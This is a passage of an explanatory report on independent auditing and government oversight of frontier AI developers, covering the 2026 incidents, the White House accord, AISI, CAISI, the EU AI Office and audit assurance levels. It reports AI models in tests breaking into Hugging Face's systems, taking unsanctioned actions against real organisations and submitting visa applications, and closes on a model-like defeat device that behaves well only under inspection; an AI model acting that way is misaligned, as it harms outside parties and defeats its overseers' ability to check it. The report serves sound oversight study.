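In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew of the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found them. The claim seems right for Anthropic, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing. It is too strong for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had detected and announced the break-in and had evidence pointing to the culprit. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team,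 and a less capable victim might never have noticed the break-in.

The order of events also suggests that outside pressure makes self-checks work better. Anthropic began its July review only after a competitor's disclosure, and it found the fourth incident because it had to prepare the relevant records for METR, which had not yet examined them. One case cannot establish how often this would happen, but an estimate of auditing's benefits that counts only what auditors themselves discover would miss it.

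Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial, and Anthropic's wider search had found nothing else as serious as its four incidents. Outsiders have no good way to judge how serious the incidents are, because the companies hold most of the records.

### Evidence that companies restrain themselves

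Developers sometimes act on problems their own tests reveal. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training of models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold in late August, which the company said had caused significant costs and delays. The commentator Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* on 28 September that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for a second time since July.

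OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and said the large run could go ahead only after smaller-scale training and tests produced more evidence of alignment. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas in June staff had traced an alarm to a real cause and let the test continue. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of its July review. In late September, as Basu reported, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI accepted costly delays in a competitive market, which is evidence that commercial pressure does not always override safety.

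It is less clear how much of that restraint OpenAI would show in quieter times. The company was under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident, and a second one could have done it serious harm. OpenAI also decides for itself how much evidence of alignment is enough to restart its training, and outsiders can't easily check that judgement. The New York Times report of brushed-aside warnings suggests a less careful company. An outside examiner with access to staff and internal records could help establish which account is fairer.

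### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports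 from all these groups and oversees the fixes. Listed companies check their accounts in a similar way, with an internal audit team, an outside audit firm and a board audit committee.

These layers could have helped in the summer. An internal team that reported directly to the board might have passed on the warnings that OpenAI staff saw in May. An external auditor could have asked whether OpenAI's monitoring covered its most dangerous tests, or checked that Irregular's sandboxes were closed. An auditor could answer these factual questions without first solving the harder problem of measuring a model's alignment.

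The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to the text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force, is overseeing the accord. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that it adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It is building a system for companies to give early warning of security problems, and its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Its first action followed another Anthropic incident, in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.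 The October meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the task force could do to a company that reported late.

The accord contained no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a softer commitment for the last layer, saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date. The report names no auditor that any of the six had already hired.

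### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticised the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped to design a company's controls could also assess them, and two companies could claim to have met the same commitment after very different examinations. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and could gain business from stricter qualifications, but the gaps are real. Each company chooses its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules, and the announced terms don't provide for an independent fund to pay the fee.

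The phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company commission an evaluation instead of an audit, and the reported terms do not specify what access the outsider must have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR broader access, under an agreement that covered transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information, but the accord does not clearly oblige any signatory to match it.

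Under the timetable, the companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and they write those standards themselves. An auditor could then confirm that a company meets its own standard without asking whether the standard is high enough. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which might reduce the differences between them. But the six companies may choose common standards that only require what all of them already do.

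The companies also haven't set a date for the auditors to finish. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no clear penalties for missing a deadline and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls should monitor. Under the reported terms, the auditor's findings go to a board committee, with no stated duty to publish them.

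The lack of a penalty and the lack of a duty to publish make each other worse. If findings were public, a company could lose customers over a bad audit even without a fine, so F in the deterrence inequality would not be zero. If findings stayed private but went to a regulator that could impose fines, the company would also risk a penalty. Without publication or such a regulator, the consequences depend mainly on directors who already have a duty to the company. A conscientious board could still do a great deal with an honest report, and directors who ignored one might find it hard to defend themselves after an accident.

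Defenders of the accord see its voluntary approach as an advantage. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord also came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, while a law requiring outside auditors nationwide could have taken much longer. A voluntary first round might show what auditors can usefully examine before lawmakers set the requirements.

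That last argument depends on someone outside the companies learning what the auditors found. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start". Before the accord, Freedman and Hadfield had called for the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed private bodies would assess developers' safety plans.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. It also reports that Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. The donation gives voters a reason to want more than the administration's assurance that the companies are keeping their promises, though it does not show that OpenAI influenced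 the terms. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who might sit on it.

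## Government testing bodies and who checks the government

The White House accord relies on auditors that the companies will choose. Government testers don't depend on client fees. Three public bodies already work on frontier models: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office. Only the AI Office can legally compel a developer to cooperate, and none is responsible for policing how its own government uses AI.

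### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in 2023 as a research body. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by its own count had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It tests many models before release, while the developer can still fix what it finds. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and with attracting leading researchers even though it pays less than the private sector. But AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it cannot stop a release.

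A tester that depends on goodwill has a reason to be lenient. In the auditor's inequality, V would be the future access that a lenient report protects, instead of future fees. However, AISI does publish unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has held back other findings.

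AISI has also had an accident like those at the companies. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge in which it gave models access to the open internet. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the incident within about an hour, and disclosed it a week later, roughly as fast as Anthropic did with its first three. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

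### The December 2026 hacking test

On 1 December, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier test networks contained a weakness for models to find, but this one had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave each model the goal of taking control of the research department's computers and left it to work alone.

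| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, because a model that solved the network three times in four would have only about a 3 per cent chance of a run of twelve (0.75¹² ≈ 0.03).

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results are good evidence of the second ability but much weaker evidence of the first, because Zero Energy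 is a single simulated network.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the caveats in AISI's technical report. The network had automated protection but no human or AI defenders responding to the attack, one Windows security feature was off, and the systems lacked the latest patches. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. But a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have produced stronger results.

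AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the test showed what the models can do, which is what OpenAI's rating is about. It did not show whether the safeguards stop a paying customer from using those capabilities. A hospital worried about criminals using GPT-6.2 Astra needs to know both. AISI also did not examine how OpenAI manages the risk internally, so this was an evaluation and not an audit.

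Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI tested a pre-release version of the model from 10 to 13 November, and that OpenAI launched the model about two weeks before the results came out. The main public consequence was advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. This advice is useful to anyone running a network, but it imposed no requirements on OpenAI.

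In this case the tester and the company agreed, but a disagreement would be a harder test of the arrangement. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ. It lists ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of powers to demand access to models and to halt their deployment.

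### How Washington interrupted British testing

AISI's access depends on the American government as well as on American companies. In late September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. That concern is sensible if a new model can find unpatched flaws, but it doesn't explain why British testers would be more dangerous than American ones. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had already declined once in the previous month to submit a model to AISI.

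The administration reversed its request after 17 days, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again. That month the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A British law might still be hard to enforce against a developer whose staff, computers and models are in California.

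### The American center

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Developers work with CAISI under voluntary agreements, and like AISI, it has no power to block a model. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let an intruder take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

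The White House has had more influence over releases than CAISI's formal role suggests. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, cites two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

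An informal request can work much faster than a law. But officials need not publish their reasons or evidence for it, and if the company complies quietly, nobody else has a decision to challenge. If officials held back a model because it was dangerous, the public could not easily distinguish that from a favour to one of the developer's competitors.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in several American laws. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, only some of whom work on the safety of frontier models.

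The Commission can start by demanding documents and information from the developer. If these don't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through its interface or to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion, which would deter a lapse that saved €200 million if the chance of discovery were at least 17 per cent.

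Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A developer does not need the Office's approval to release a model.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through this process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty. They also commit to giving external evaluators free access to the model after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

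These commitments are more specific than those in the White House accord, but the developer still finds and appoints its own evaluator. The second exemption could be important while there are few qualified evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and demonstrate its compliance by other means.

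| Body | Access to models | What it publishes | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary | Test results, methods, its own incident | None |
| CAISI | Voluntary | Some test results and technical guidance | None |
| EU AI Office | Compulsory since August 2026 | Guidance and the Code; no general duty to publish evaluations | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

### Which tests a public body should run

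*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares auditing in nine industries to work out how governments and private firms should divide the auditing of AI. Its three steps are to assess how dangerous the industry is, how sensitive the information is that an auditor must see, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. The higher these are, the stronger the case for a public body doing the audits itself. A private auditor's mistaken or biased result can do more damage in a dangerous industry. Using a private auditor also adds another place from which secrets can leak, and the auditor may skimp on expensive checks that its client doesn't want to pay for.

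Advanced AI ranks high on all three counts, so Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need white-box access to a model's inner workings or partial "grey-box" access. They think private firms under public oversight could more efficiently run black-box tests, which only query the model, and audit a company's governance and security. Governments would need extensive access to models and facilities, and perhaps hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States.

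The comparison shows how other industries divide the work, but it is weaker evidence that this division caused their safety records. Nuclear regulators, one of the paper's models for staffing, can also refuse a licence. AISI has the expertise but lacks that power, and the extra inspections in Gujarat led to many more citations but few more penalties. The recommendation would also give the most sensitive tests to an institution with its own interests.

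### Governments as customers and promoters

In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, on the same day, announced a partnership with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services. The same department was responsible for both. Chi Onwurah, a House of Commons committee chair, objected in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that the head of ARIA, a public research funding body, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep both positions. She called this a clear conflict of interest.

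Britain's government also hopes to build an industry that checks AI. In its 2025 plan, it estimated that AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year to Britain by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help domestic firms win that business. AISI might then be slow to expose a bad British auditor, much as a ministry that promotes an industry can be slow to regulate it.

CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. In 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely as those using leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The finding may well be right, and it is useful to buyers. But the US government promotes American AI abroad and so had an interest in the result. Readers would have more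 reason to trust it if an outside team reproduced it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic shows what can happen when a government is both a developer's customer and its overseer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

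In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

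Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance, because agencies can buy some data about Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to combine it into a picture of a person's life. On that view, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out mass surveillance.

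The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations could go ahead. One democratic argument for this position is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, whereas nobody elected Anthropic's managers. A commander also needs to know that software will not reject an instruction halfway through an operation.

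Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that the judge thought the Pentagon had punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to block uses the department considered authorised. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it for defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

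The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits, and verification would not settle that. But each also feared conduct it could not observe. Anthropic had few ways to check how the military used Claude on secret networks, and the department worried that Anthropic could change the model without its knowledge. An examiner with security clearance could have compared the installed copy of Claude with an approved one and checked a sample of usage records against the contract. Such checks might have made a compromise easier, although the department objected to the restrictions themselves.

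The department's response may also discourage other companies from refusing uses they think are dangerous. If one developer loses government work for refusing, its competitors have a financial reason to accept.

### Who can check the government

Laws written for AI companies do not cover much of what governments do with AI. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act would exclude lawful federal activity. Older forms of oversight remain, but each depends on someone being allowed to see what the government is doing.

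Courts could examine the Pentagon's decision because Anthropic received a formal notice and could show what it stood to lose. People don't receive a notice when an agency secretly uses AI to watch them. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not prove that the government would intercept their messages. They had no proof because the programme was secret. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets, which sometimes ends a case.

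Legislators can summon witnesses and withhold funding. In October 2026 the British committee heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from the companies, and finally from AISI and government officials, so it could question each group about the previous group's evidence. Secrecy makes such comparisons much harder. In March 2013 the head of US intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate committee that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked him, knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so in public. The public learned the truth in June, when Edward Snowden leaked the agency's documents.

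Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US departments, can read classified files. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. A secret court had approved all four applications without discovering these problems. The defense secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate those who had sued.

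The Pentagon has an independent testing office too, which Congress created in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge the weapons they wanted to buy. The office reports to Congress every year and puts sensitive findings in classified versions because an enemy could exploit a published list of a weapon's faults. Voters then have to rely on the legislators who read those versions. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half. Public tests like AISI's can only partly make up for this, because a military version of a model may have different safeguards and instructions from the commercial version.

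Employees may be the only people who know that a secret programme has gone wrong. A 1998 law lets US intelligence staff take an urgent concern to Congress through an inspector general, but officials can obstruct this process. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible, but the acting head of US intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Staff who give classified information to the press risk prison.

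Britain gives permanent inspectors access to its intelligence agencies' secrets. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads an office that inspects the agencies' use of surveillance and publishes an annual report. Similar inspectors could examine a military AI system's records and publish whether its use stayed within stated limits, without describing the operations. They would still need technical staff and a way to find what an agency had not shown them. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner's office that it had been storing intercepted data unlawfully. People inside MI5 had known of the problem for more than a year.

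## What a full audit of an AI company would require

An AI company could keep its auditor from learning about an important model by never mentioning it, as MI5 kept information from its inspectors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues tried to design an audit that would reduce this risk. The paper came out in January 2026 with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Brundage co-founded the institute and, in *The Launch of AVERI*, described it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make outside audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". It works on standards and policy and does not carry out audits itself.

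AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff and two years of work, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its funders were Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company. Some current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, also donated. Fathom promotes licensed private verifiers and the AI Underwriting Company works on insuring AI, so both have a stake in audits becoming common. Staff from both are among the paper's more than 40 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it.

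### Why the audit covers the whole company

An auditor can assess a model correctly and still draw the wrong conclusions about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer runs many models, including research versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the auditor may examine only the safest. The company may also change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the audit, which can make the model more dangerous.

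A system can also be unsafe even when each part seems safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still answer it when it is split into ten innocent-looking questions asked in separate conversations. A company can guard its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) poorly protected. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

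The break-ins of July 2026 support this argument. The OpenAI models that entered Hugging Face's computers were running in an internal test, so an auditor who examined only the products for sale would have had no reason to look at them.

The paper therefore asks the lead auditor to examine the company's models and software, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews and decision records show who can stop a release and whether the people who write the safety documents are pressured to reach a particular conclusion.

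### Which risks an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk:

- criminals or states misusing a model, for example to build weapons or attack computers
- a model behaving in ways that nobody intended, including escaping human control
- theft or sabotage of models and data
- harm that grows out of people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm

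They compared the list with the 300 most recent reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. Every report fitted the list except those that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the harms people have noticed, but little evidence that it covers risks that have not yet caused an incident.

The list leaves out slower changes to society, such as workers losing skills because they let AI do their analysis. An auditor could hardly trace such a change to one company's decision. The list is still broader than two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which do not cover the fourth category. An auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws could ignore a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

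For each risk, the auditor would first check whether the company's claims are true. This check achieves little if the company makes only vague claims, such as the paper's example, "we thought about safety before deploying this system". The auditor would therefore also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Best practice is the hardest standard to apply because the industry has not agreed on detailed criteria, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same safeguard.

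### What auditors need to see

The paper sorts access to a model into four types. The second type includes the first, and the third includes the second. The fourth is separate and can accompany any of the others.

| Type of access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions |
| Grey-box | Some signs of how it reached them, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gave to possible words |
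| White-box | Its weights, its design and all its internal activity |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, logs, company documents, versions with few safeguards, or permission to retrain the model |

Documents alone may not help an auditor much. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. AVERI's plan includes staff interviews at every level of assurance, and at higher levels auditors could interview anyone relevant.

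Companies have good reasons to limit access. A spy could bribe or hack anyone with access to the weights, and an auditor who works for two rivals might carry ideas from one to the other. The paper suggests a method used in company mergers, in which a small "clean team" studies secret files in an isolated room or computer system and takes no part in business decisions that the secrets could affect. Auditors could also work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or divide the most sensitive material among themselves so that nobody sees all of it.

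Software may eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions. Anthropic and Britain's AISI have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. Until it works at full scale, access will depend partly on trust in the auditors. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst about what it withheld, as financial auditors can when a client blocks their work.

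### How to keep auditors independent

Under the AVERI plan, a lead auditor could not own shares in the company they audit, and an audit firm could not audit systems it had helped to design. Anyone moving between a developer and an audit firm would first have to wait out a cooling-off period. The firm should also avoid depending on any one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees coming from one client.

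This limit is hard to meet because frontier AI has so few developers. If one firm audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees and had no other work, each would supply 17 per cent of the firm's income. The paper suggests raising the limit or having auditors take other clients outside frontier AI. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors other than through the company they audit, with progress by the end of 2026, but does not recommend a specific one.

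Other evaluators have since proposed similar rules. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls on all frontier developers to place outside evaluators inside their companies. The signatories want these evaluators to control what they write and to accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. AVERI and METR helped found the forum, so the letter partly restates AVERI's own position.

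The letter followed an essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving embedded outsiders about the same access as the company's own risk teams, along with the right to publish. Working inside a company would help an auditor notice what the documents leave out. Chiodo told Krywko that it could also make the auditor reluctant to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". American regulators already station inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest banks, so the practice remains usable despite this risk. Rotating the inspectors would reduce the risk, but few people could do the job in frontier AI.

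Amodei also reserved Anthropic's right to redact secret or legally protected material from the published findings, though it could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction follows that rule, so AVERI proposes that the auditor, who has read the full version, state publicly whether the redacted version is fair.

### The four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how thoroughly auditors investigate. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to indicate how much confidence a finding deserves, not how safe a company is, so auditors could issue an AAL-3 report saying that a company's safeguards are terrible.

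In an **AAL-1 (limited assurance)** audit, the auditors examine one system. They query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch off some safeguards, and receive a small number of internal documents. They take most of the company's statements on trust, including its account of how it trained the model. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. In an example from the paper, auditors report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. A hospital group reading that report would learn something about the system but very little about the company.

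An **AAL-2** audit provides moderate assurance. The auditors study one or more systems and the company's wider practices. With grey-box access, they review records of past incidents and samples of training logs, and interview staff in several departments. They also repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

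The first assumption matters a great deal. Suppose a company runs 50 systems and the auditors pick 10 at random. If five of the systems are badly managed, the auditors have a 69 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If only one system is dangerous, they have a 20 per cent chance of picking it. An AAL-2 audit is therefore much better at detecting widespread carelessness than at detecting a single well-hidden problem.

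At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the auditors have white-box access to every model and may examine any decision or system. They watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They also account for the company's computing power, so that it cannot easily train a model in secret. Even very good records might leave room for a hidden frontier model. If the company's chips can perform 10^28 operations in a year and the auditors can account for 98 per cent of them, the remaining 2 per cent is 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the training threshold in several American laws. The auditors still have to trust that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent.

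An AAL-4 (very high assurance) audit is designed to catch a company that cheats at every opportunity. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and the hardware produces evidence of what it has run. The remaining risks are methods of evasion that nobody has thought of and undiscovered flaws in the cryptography. Rival states might need this level of assurance to trust an agreement on AI.

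| Level | Duration | Rough cost | When it might be feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

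The costs are rough estimates, and the last two dates were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, that a company could count as leading if it has produced a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They set no deadline for either group. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

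The reported terms of the White House accord do not specify a level, so a signatory could keep its promise with a three-week AAL-1 examination of one product.

### Volkswagen and the problem of behaving well for the inspector

An audit is of little use if the thing being tested behaves differently once the auditor leaves. Volkswagen deceived American regulators this way for years. Its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

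The laboratories had measured the cars' emissions correctly, so repeating their tests would have produced the same misleading result. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered in 2013 that emissions were higher on the road, by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the legal limit by a factor of 15 to 35. The company blamed technical faults and admitted the deception only in September 2015, after California's regulator had run more tests and American officials had threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models.

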